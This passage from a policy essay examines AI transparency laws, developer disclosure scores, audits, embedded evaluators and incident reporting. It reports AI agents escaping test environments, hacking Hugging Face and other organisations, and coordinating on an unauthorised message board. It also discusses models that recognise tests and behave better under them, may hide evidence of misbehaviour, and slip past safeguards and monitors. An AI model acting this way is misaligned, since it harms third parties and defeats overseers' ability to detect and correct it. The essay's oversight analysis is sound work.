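Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework that describes their thresholds for catastrophic risk, their safeguards, their use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights and their response to serious incidents. They must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, except reasonable statements made in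 good faith. The penalty is up to $1 million for each violation.

Some information goes only to the state. Under California's SB 53, large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The public can't obtain these summaries through a records request. They cover a period that the public reports miss, because a company must publish a report only when it makes a model available to others. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked another company. One of them was a more capable system that OpenAI had not released (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…*), so SB 53 did not yet require a public report on it.

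A company may be franker in these summaries than in a public document. SB 53 does not let the officials who read them block a release, but California has begun to recruit people who can judge them. One writer of the Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues has since moved to the Office of Emergency Services. Another has joined Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI. The state is therefore competing for experts with the companies whose reports they would read.

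New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027, puts similar duties on large developers, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 takes the same approach, and most of its duties start in 2028.

The European Union relies more on disclosure to officials. Developers that sign its code of practice send the EU's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model that they class as posing systemic risk. They publish summaries of these documents only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can leave out sensitive parts. The main document that developers must publish is a summary of training data, which the AI Act requires for general-purpose models whether or not they pose systemic risk. Seven of the 13 companies that Wan and colleagues scored had signed the whole code by late 2025, and xAI had signed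 part of it. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek were among those that hadn't signed, and they have to show in some other way that they comply with the Act. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which for the largest companies is far more than $1 million per violation.

Companies have started to fight compulsory publication in court. At the end of 2025 xAI sued to stop California from enforcing AB 2013, a separate law on training data. According to National Law Review's *THE UNMAKING OF GROK* (2026), xAI argues that the details of its datasets are trade secrets, which the state would be taking without compensation. It also argues that forced disclosure violates the right to free speech, and that consumers care much more about how a product performs than about its training data. The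 last argument is fair for ordinary users, but researchers need this information to check whether a model has trained on the questions used to test it. Safety frameworks reveal fewer commercial secrets than lists of data do, though a company could try the free-speech argument against them too.

### Scoring developers' disclosures

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the most systematic comparison of what developers publish. Its team, led from Stanford University, scores each company on 100 yes-or-no questions called indicators. The team based the 2025 indicators on AI research and experience with earlier editions, and outside reviewers commented on them. Thirty-four indicators cover the resources behind a model, such as data, computing power and energy; 30 cover the model itself, including its abilities, risks and release; and 36 cover how people use it and how the company responds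 to problems.

Two members of the team independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the scores and settled their disagreements by discussion. Companies could then dispute their scores or supply more information, which raised the average by almost ten points.

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025, the most recent edition. IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

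The fall from 58 to 40.69 is hard to interpret because the team changed the test between the two years. It kept only nine indicators as they were, adapted 36 and wrote 55 new ones. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team made several indicators stricter so that companies would earn points only for useful information. In the earlier editions, for example, a company could earn a point for any clear description of several abilities, even one as vague as "text generation". In 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have in the later stages of training.

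The group of companies assessed also changed, with DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney scored for the first time. Only seven companies prepared their own reports in 2025, down from 14 a year earlier. The team compiled reports for the other six from public information. These scored about half as well, partly because companies preparing their own reports can disclose information that outsiders could not have found.

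Seven of the nine companies scored in both years did worse in 2025. Comparing only these companies removes the effect of the newcomers, but not the effect of the harder questions. The best evidence of a real decline is that companies stopped disclosing particular facts. In 2024 AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data as 1.2 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power. Neither company disclosed this information in 2025. OpenAI had also described how it used automated systems and human reviewers to catch people who broke its rules, but gave much less detail in the system card for its o3 model. Some companies have become more secretive, though the 17-point drop is not a good measure of how much.

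The total score is a poor guide to safety because every indicator counts equally. A company gets one point for disclosing how much water it used in training, the same as it gets for publishing its tests for dangerous abilities. OpenAI scored only 35 in 2025, yet it was among the four companies that published risk tests at release. Releasing a model's weights doesn't guarantee a high score, since Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all did so and finished in the bottom half.

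IBM's result still shows that a company can answer nearly all of these questions and stay in business, although IBM doesn't compete to build the most powerful models. The three highest-scoring companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers want more information because they take on some of a model's risks when they build it into their own products. If so, large customers may be able to get information that the public can't.

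### Whether publication changes conduct

Companies publish more when asked. In 2024, they each gave the Index's team new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Laws also affect what they publish. Google has added harmful manipulation, one of the four systemic risks in the EU's code, to its safety framework. There is much less evidence that having to publish changes how companies test or secure their models, and OpenAI's record under SB 53 gives some reason to doubt that it does.

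In May 2026 OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit the new legal requirements in California and the EU. The company says in it that the older Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach. The new framework provides for rating each new model from one to three on each of the EU code's four risks, including loss of control. According to a Romanian news report, Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026), the Midas Project found no such ratings in the system cards for a preview of GPT-5.6, for GPT-5.6 itself or for GPT-6 Astra.

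OpenAI denies that it broke the law. It had assessed these models under the Preparedness Framework and given Astra the top rating, "critical", for hacking. The Midas Project replies that the framework has no separate assessment of loss of control, which is a serious omission after the July hack. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI assigned the missing ratings but failed to publish them, or failed to do what the framework describes by never assigning them.

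The July hack raised a similar question about a more demanding promise, OpenAI's policy of temporarily pausing development of models that cross a certain line. Safety experts told Nolan that the models involved in the hack might have crossed it. Such a rule takes effect only if the company accepts that a model has crossed the line, and the company has strong commercial reasons not to.

A company can also withdraw a safety commitment instead of breaking it. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic did this openly, so anyone could see what it had dropped, but publication didn't prevent the change. SB 53 permits such changes as long as the company publishes the new version and its reasons.

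Critics can fairly conclude from these cases that disclosure is becoming a formality. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said SB 53 sets a low floor because a company need only adopt a plan of its own choosing, communicate honestly about it and change it as needed. A law that punishes companies for breaking promises but not for making weak ones also gives them a reason to promise less and to word their promises loosely. OpenAI's defence of GPT-5.3-Codex depended on a loosely worded rule.

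Supporters of disclosure reply that others can hold a company to what it publishes. Without the frameworks, the Midas Project would have had no rules to compare OpenAI's releases against. Published statements can also count against a company under older laws on business conduct. The attorney general's suit calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

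Outsiders can check whether a company has kept a safety commitment only if the commitment is precise. They can check a promise to publish a rating for loss of control with every model, but not a promise to take appropriate measures. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say California must choose how detailed companies' frameworks should be as it puts SB 53 into practice. Requiring more detail would make it harder for companies to reinterpret a rule to suit themselves after the event. It would also force them to revise their frameworks more often as tests and models change, and each revision is a chance to weaken the frameworks.

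## What auditors, outside researchers and employees can reveal

Even a precise promise needs someone who can check whether the company kept it. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project couldn't read OpenAI's full test results or question the staff who had interpreted the rules. Auditors read confidential records under contract, independent researchers test the public products, and employees see how the company makes decisions. The company has some power over all of them, because it controls the auditors' access, can close the researchers' accounts and can fire the employees.

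### What an audit can establish

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed proposal for auditing AI companies. Outside experts would use non-public information to verify developers' claims about safety and security, and to judge the developers' systems and practices against relevant standards. Several contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which test AI models and would probably get some of the auditing work.

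An auditor can assess a model correctly and still misjudge the company that built it. A developer may put strong filters on its chatbot while its engineers use a more capable model internally with wider permissions. It may give a model new tools after the audit, or secure its public service but leave its stored weights poorly protected. Brundage and colleagues call these mistakes abstraction errors, because the auditor mistakes one part for the whole. They want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. Thieves have already stolen research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies, and tests of a public product would not have exposed the weakness that let them in.

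How much an audit proves depends on how much the auditor has to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels:

| Level | Time and evidence | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1: limited** | Weeks; tests of several versions of a model, some with filters off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that need skilled prompting; any deliberate concealment |
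| **2: moderate** | Months; samples of training and testing records, full safety documents, interviews across the company | Careless practice; selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| **3: high** | Years; all models and their weights, all relevant staff and decisions, continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Collusion; compromised monitoring or hardware |
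| **4: very high** | Continuous; several independent teams, tamper-evident records, surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The company in the earlier example publishes its model's 10% success rate at hacking and leaves out the 60% it reached with expert tools. A level 1 auditor with three weeks might also use standard tools, get a similar result and honestly report it. A level 2 auditor would repeat a sample of the company's own tests and look through records of others, so she would have a good chance of finding the 60% figure. She could also check whether staff had followed the company's release rules, which is what the Midas Project wanted to know about GPT-5.3-Codex. But she would still be assuming that the company hadn't hidden a whole series of tests from her.

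At level 3, an auditor could state that no training run above an agreed size had gone undetected. Brundage and colleagues think level 4, which borrows from the verification of arms control treaties, might one day be needed to check an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle for a company that counts as a large developer under the state laws, since $1 million is less than 0.2% of its yearly revenue. Feasibility is a bigger problem. In January 2026 they considered level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible for now. They recommended level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

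Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage by its models among the first level 1 audits. METR (2026) later reviewed the equivalent report on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic supplied unredacted. METR (2026) also reviewed a section of another Anthropic report, on the risks of automating AI research, and judged that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey about the use of its models, but METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

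This is good evidence that an outside expert can reject a company's reasoning and publish the rejection. METR also kept its access, which Anthropic widened later in the year. Readers still have to trust METR about anything the company removed. METR tries to make this easier by stating how much redactions matter. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four companies gave it their most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning. METR declared that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

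### Compulsory and voluntary audits

From January 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to National Law Review (2026). The auditor must have expertise in the safety of frontier models and no financial conflicts of interest. The audit must assess the company's internal controls and whether the company substantially complies with the state's law. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted report and send them to the state. A company that fails to get an audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for later violations.

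The Illinois audit should settle disputes about whether a company followed its own framework, though an auditor could truthfully certify compliance with a weak one. Under the law, the company also hires its own auditor and presumably pays for the audit.

The only federal measure is a voluntary accord that executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. They agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). That wording arguably covers a firm that spends three weeks on one procedure as well as one that spends a year examining the whole company.

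### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised more than this. Earlier in September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, and Altman said OpenAI would give them "employee-like access". An embedded evaluator works on the company's premises and can follow a model through training, whereas an ordinary tester might see only the finished model.

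The companies then negotiated over what evaluators could publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, although Amodei had said evaluators should publish "without editorial control". The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. The fear about trade secrets is reasonable, since an evaluator may work at several laboratories in turn. But details of how a company trained a model can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk, so protecting the secret may also hide the risk.

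Anthropic's agreement with METR in mid-October came fairly close to its promise. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions but can't veto findings, and METR can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing what it covers.

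Other evaluators get less access and less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic says it may widen SecureBio's access and publication rights after the review.

OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research will send six people for four months to examine whether models try to subvert the controls on them, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will check the quality of OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's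 researchers.

These arrangements fall well short of what Altman promised. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, decides on any request for more access, and can redact confidential information from the report. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. A researcher complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

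OpenAI told the broadcaster that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Apollo can ask to speak to staff whom OpenAI hasn't already approved, and both Apollo and Transluce can say publicly how restrictions affected their conclusions. Transluce will also give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. These are real protections, because refusing a request may harm OpenAI more if the public learns of it.

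The ban on publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally is harder to defend. One of the models that hacked another company in July was unreleased, so Transluce could find a similar problem and be unable to tell the public. Another gap, which the commentator Zvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

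### Outside researchers and flaw reports

Independent researchers can examine whatever they like in a public product, and the company doesn't choose them. They may know a language, an illness or a kind of fraud that the company's testers don't. But they normally see only a model's answers. If a researcher spends a week trying to extract instructions for a weapon, the company's monitoring may be unable to tell her from an attacker, and she may lose her account or face a lawsuit for breaking the terms of use.

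*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a reporting process for flaws in AI systems that borrows from computer security. The researcher follows agreed rules on testing and fills in a standard report, so that the company can reproduce the flaw and judge how urgent it is. The company accepts reports of many kinds of flaw and offers a legal safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. Shared infrastructure then passes the report to other developers and anyone else the flaw may affect.

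Software companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. Brundage and colleagues admire them for giving people a clear and continuing incentive to look for flaws. A conventional bounty fits AI less well. A software bug can usually be reproduced at will, but a chatbot may give a dangerous answer once in fifty attempts, so the report has to include how often the flaw appears. One company's bounty covers only that company's products, but a prompt that gets past one model's safeguards may also work on rivals' models. A bounty limited to security might also exclude biased medical advice, which harms people even when there is no attacker.

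One objection to safe harbours is that criminals would call themselves researchers. Brundage and colleagues support safe harbours only if they are targeted, don't create a gap in liability and require researchers to follow established best practice. Requiring researchers to report flaws promptly and privately would also help. This would be a small burden on an honest researcher, but a criminal would have to disclose the flaw he wanted to use. A safe harbour that a company offers voluntarily binds only that company, so the researcher could still face action from prosecutors or anyone else with a claim against her.

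### Employees and whistleblower protection

Employees know which tests their company decided not to run and which warnings managers overruled. An auditor may never think to ask about either. But OpenAI used to have departing staff sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after Vox reported on it in May 2024. The next month, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

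The new state laws partly fill this gap. Illinois forbids companies to retaliate against covered employees who report a violation of the state's AI law, or who report conduct that creates a substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic AI risk, even if that conduct is legal. Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal channel for safety concerns and tell employees about their rights.

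California's SB 53 offers similar protection, but only to employees whose jobs involve assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who came across a hidden test result might have to rely on older, more general laws. SB 53 protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company with the authority to deal with the problem. It doesn't list journalists or outside evaluators.

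That omission matters now that evaluators work alongside employees. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026 for breaking its rules on handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with third-party evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders can't tell who is right. Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their phones. If that fear is widespread, embedded evaluators will learn less from interviewing employees, whatever access their contracts give them.

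Zvi also quotes Balesni's account of watching outside auditors negotiate with OpenAI over small improvements in access, although Altman had already publicly promised much more.

Nobody outside government yet knows how many employees have used the new protections. California's attorney general must publish anonymised figures every year, starting in January 2027. A low number could mean that little was wrong, that companies fixed problems internally or that employees didn't trust the law.

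### Payment, staffing and time

Auditors who depend on a few large clients have reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, whose accounts passed audits before the companies collapsed in scandal. From level 3 upwards, they want someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit. Funding arrangements currently vary. Anthropic pays Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, to work as an embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already had a business partnership. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

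Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI beyond computing power, equipment and workspace. METR says it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Independent funding removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but evaluators still need the company's consent to come back. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI sets different terms for each assessor and has the final say on much of what they investigate. A law such as Illinois's reduces evaluators' dependence on the company by requiring it to find an auditor every year, though the company can still look for a lenient one.

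Qualified people are also scarce. Two people, one from METR and one from the research group Redwood, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses, which suggests that a larger team would have found more. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory. He points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Investigators can hand some of the reading to AI, but those who spent six days at OpenAI after the July hack found that AI agents had much worse judgement than human researchers.

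Every auditor gives attackers another place to steal secrets from. Attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, though METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Working on site with the company's own equipment lowers this risk but makes it easier for the company to watch what the auditors do.

Some evaluators lose access before the company finishes its safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested GPT-5.5 before release and in six hours found a universal jailbreak, a way past the model's safeguards that works for many kinds of request. OpenAI says it fixed the problem and that its own outside testers confirmed the fix. But the institute couldn't properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), so the public has only OpenAI's word that the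 fix worked. The simplest remedy would be to give the same evaluators a few days to repeat their attack on the version the company intends to release. Companies also change models after release, usually without inviting evaluators back.

### Models that recognise tests

Even an auditor with enough money, staff and time would still face models that can tell when they are being tested. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models both test material and records of real use. Shown one of each, the best model would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Newer models may well do better.

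A model's ability to recognise tests distorts the results only if the model behaves differently when it does, and Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI found that awareness of tests and oversight affects what models do. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks, but recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. It will misbehave in 5% of the other 20%, so testers will report a rate of 1%. Running more tests of the same kind would make them more confident in the wrong figure.

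Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and evaluators can search it for signs that a model recognises it is being tested. This is a strong reason to give evaluators the raw reasoning, which the public normally doesn't see. The method works only while the reasoning remains readable and reflects how the model reaches its answer. OpenAI has said the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra became harder to monitor.

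Records of ordinary work partly avoid the problem, because nobody staged the work as a test. Apollo plans to examine whether OpenAI's models have attempted subversion while staff were using them internally, which an outsider with access only to the public product could not do. But a model that expects monitoring may also behave well during ordinary work, and METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems could cover up evidence of misbehaviour. Evaluators who rely on a company's records therefore need to check that the models couldn't have altered them.

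## How AI incidents are detected and reported

An incident report describes what an AI model did, whereas audits and tests estimate how it might behave. For anyone to learn from an incident, someone has to notice it, trace it to an AI system, decide that it is serious enough to report, and report it. Other people then have to compare it with similar cases and act on it. In July 2026, OpenAI did not notice when its models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face noticed the hack itself.

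*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts an event as an incident if it caused harm or was a near miss, meaning it could have caused harm but did not.

### Where cases drop out

Losses compound at each step. Suppose 1,000 incidents occur, people notice 20% of them, and each of the five later steps loses a fifth of the cases that reach it. About 66 incidents then lead to action. If a new law made companies report every case they judged reportable, the number would rise to 82. If people instead noticed 40% of incidents, it would rise to 131. These figures are invented, but they show why a reporting requirement achieves little when most incidents go unnoticed.

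People often notice harm without telling anyone who could fix its cause. Wei and Heim cite a European Commission poll on faulty products, in which 81% of consumers who reported a problem told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a government agency. Someone who gets dangerous advice from a pharmacy's chatbot will probably complain to the pharmacy, which may never tell the model's developer. Other harms are nearly invisible to the victim. A rejected job applicant usually can't tell that a model marked her down unfairly. By contrast, a pilot will almost certainly notice a large bird hitting the windscreen, and one study estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the reporting systems of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

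Victims who know that something went wrong may not know which model was involved. *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, The Future Society's summary of a meeting of 36 experts in London in December 2025, attributes this partly to contracts. Confidentiality clauses typically keep a model's developer and the companies that build products on it from seeing each other's data, so each can plausibly say the other was at fault. Identifiers attached to AI agents might make incidents faster to trace.

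A company that has traced an incident may still decide that the rules don't cover it. Wei and Heim describe carmakers that told American regulators that defects didn't exist or had nothing to do with safety. One later recalled cars for the fault the regulators had identified. Some states' data breach laws exempted encrypted data, so companies didn't report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

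A company can also detect a warning sign and not report it. British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a mass school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026).

Public databases record some of the incidents that companies don't report. The best known are the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Vulnerability Database, which take submissions from anyone and publish those that pass a check. The OECD runs a monitor that searches the web for news reports of incidents. Most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society, not from the companies that have the technical records. Wei and Heim think such databases raise awareness but often lack the details that would help prevent a repeat. The number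 of entries is also a poor measure of harm, since it can rise because AI does more damage, more people use it or journalists pay more attention.

Comparing incidents requires people to record them in the same way. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found that voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced records that analysts couldn't compare. For example, one hospital may record "wrong dose" and another "software error" for the same fault.

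The experts who can interpret an incident report often have no power to act on it. The Future Society points out that governments set up their AI safety institutes to give technical advice rather than enforce rules, and that regulators with enforcement powers often lack the expertise. A company can also be slow to act on an incident it has detected itself. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports California's allegation that, on 20 September 2026, OpenAI detected within minutes that an agent in a training run had left its test environment and reached an outside chatbot. Nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened.

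### The intrusions of 2026

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI traced the attack to its own models on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had left the test environment. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of them only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. METR reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not authorised. No human reviewer could have read all of these in time, but a monitoring system would have needed to flag only a few of the messages.

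In a slower case, OpenAI's agents gained access to the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that California's complaint also refers to non-public data that OpenAI's models accessed on Australian government websites in June.

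Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its Claude models had broken into three outside organisations during tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the earliest of these tests to April. OpenAI was quicker, publishing an account of an incident on 20 September by the 25th, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

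| What the agents reached | Date | Who noticed or announced it | When outsiders learned | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three organisations (Anthropic's models) | From April | Anthropic announced it | 30 July | Up to about four months |
| Australia's Medicare portal (OpenAI's models) | 18 June | Not the Australian government | 10 September | 84 days |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI's models) | 11–13 July | Hugging Face noticed it | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | 5 days from the start; 10 days for OpenAI's role |
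| An outside chatbot (an OpenAI model) | 20 September | OpenAI noticed it | By 25 September | Up to 5 days |

These delays are not strictly comparable, because some end when the public learned of the incident, while the Australian one ends when a government did. Still, the public learned of the attack on Hugging Face within days because the company had its own security staff and chose to disclose it. If an agent had broken into a small charity's website, the charity might not have noticed, or might have assumed the intruder was an ordinary hacker.

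The table also omits undisclosed cases. California alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents of lost control by mid-November 2026 but had told investigators about more than 80. If so, the public knew of at most about a third of them. The larger figure is OpenAI's own count of the times it lost control of agents during testing, not of successful attacks.

### Mandatory, voluntary and hybrid schemes

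Mandatory reporting works best for serious harm that a company can't easily deny. According to one estimate that Wei and Heim cite, manufacturers' compulsory reports make up 90% of the reports in MedWatch, the central database of the US Food and Drug Administration. Mandatory reporting may also make companies more careful. After states required companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general, consumer complaints of identity theft fell by an average of 10.1%. This is more direct evidence of an effect on safety than anyone has yet produced for system cards or safety frameworks, but data breaches are easier to define than AI incidents.

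Serious harm is rare, so a reporting scheme limited to it misses most of the warnings. In one hospital study, less than 1% of reported incidents caused major harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and 82% caused none. Another estimate puts near misses at up to 300 for every harmful event. Nobody knows whether AI incidents follow the same pattern. If they do, a wider scheme could collect hundreds of reports for each one collected under a law that covers only deaths and injuries.

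Voluntary schemes can gather these smaller warnings because people don't have to decide whether a legal definition applies. But companies have the most reason to keep quiet about the worst cases, which could bring lawsuits and bad publicity. Experts convened by The Future Society thought that purely voluntary schemes would miss serious harms and that purely compulsory ones might produce reports written only to satisfy the law.

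CSET recommends a hybrid reporting system. Companies would have to report certain incidents, organisations and individuals could report others voluntarily, and members of the public and journalists would have their own channel. All three would use a common format under national rules, and an independent agency would investigate significant incidents, much as transport safety boards investigate crashes. CSET made this recommendation before California passed SB 53, but the United States still has no system this comprehensive.

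Wei and Heim also warn against combining these channels too closely. A scheme can aim to help people learn from mistakes or to punish those who make them, but few schemes do both well. An engineer will hesitate to report her own error to an agency that can fine her employer. They propose running separate schemes, so that the people who collect voluntary reports aren't the people who impose penalties. However, two agencies may then each hold part of the evidence about the same fault, and someone has to combine it.

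### Near misses in aviation

Proposals for AI incident reporting most often cite the Aviation Safety Reporting System as a model. Since 1975, pilots, air traffic controllers and others in American aviation have used it to report near misses and hazards in confidence. By 2023 it had received more than two million reports, or over 40,000 a year on average. It regularly warns the industry about hazards and has found some that no other source revealed.

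The FAA regulates airlines, but it chose NASA, which has no regulatory power over them, to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes names and identifying details from the reports, and with certain exceptions the FAA can't use them to punish anyone. The FAA also involved airlines and their staff early in the design. A pilot who nearly lands on the wrong runway therefore has good reason to report it, and other pilots can learn from the mistake before it causes a collision.

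Two million reports show that people will describe their mistakes under the right conditions. But the number of reports doesn't measure how often mistakes happen, because some pilots report much more readily than others. A sudden rise in reports could mean that flying has become more dangerous or that more people trust the system.

An attempt to copy the scheme for American railways largely failed, so an independent operator and a promise of confidentiality were evidently not enough. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a confidential system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, and some of those withdrew because they thought it was ineffective.

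AI developers may resemble railways more than airlines. They compete fiercely and guard technical details that an investigator would need. Labour unions help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes, but AI companies have almost no unions. Nearly everyone who could report an aviation incident works in aviation, whereas a general-purpose model can cause harm in a hospital, a bank or a school. Wei and Heim are right to doubt that the scheme would work unchanged for AI. Its protections for individual reporters might transfer more easily than the whole scheme, because engineers at AI companies fear for their jobs much as pilots do.

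### Legal definitions and deadlines

California's SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. New York and Illinois both set a limit of 72 hours, which Illinois shortens to 24 hours for urgent cases.

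Short deadlines force companies to report before they understand what happened. California lets them file an amended report later, and the EU also accepts an incomplete first report. Accepting incomplete reports seems sensible for AI, since an investigation can take weeks and officials may need to warn others on the first day.

California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that takes three months to notice its agents in someone else's network hasn't missed the deadline. The rule could discourage developers from monitoring their agents, although those that don't monitor them take the larger risk that a victim finds the agents first.

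The text of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

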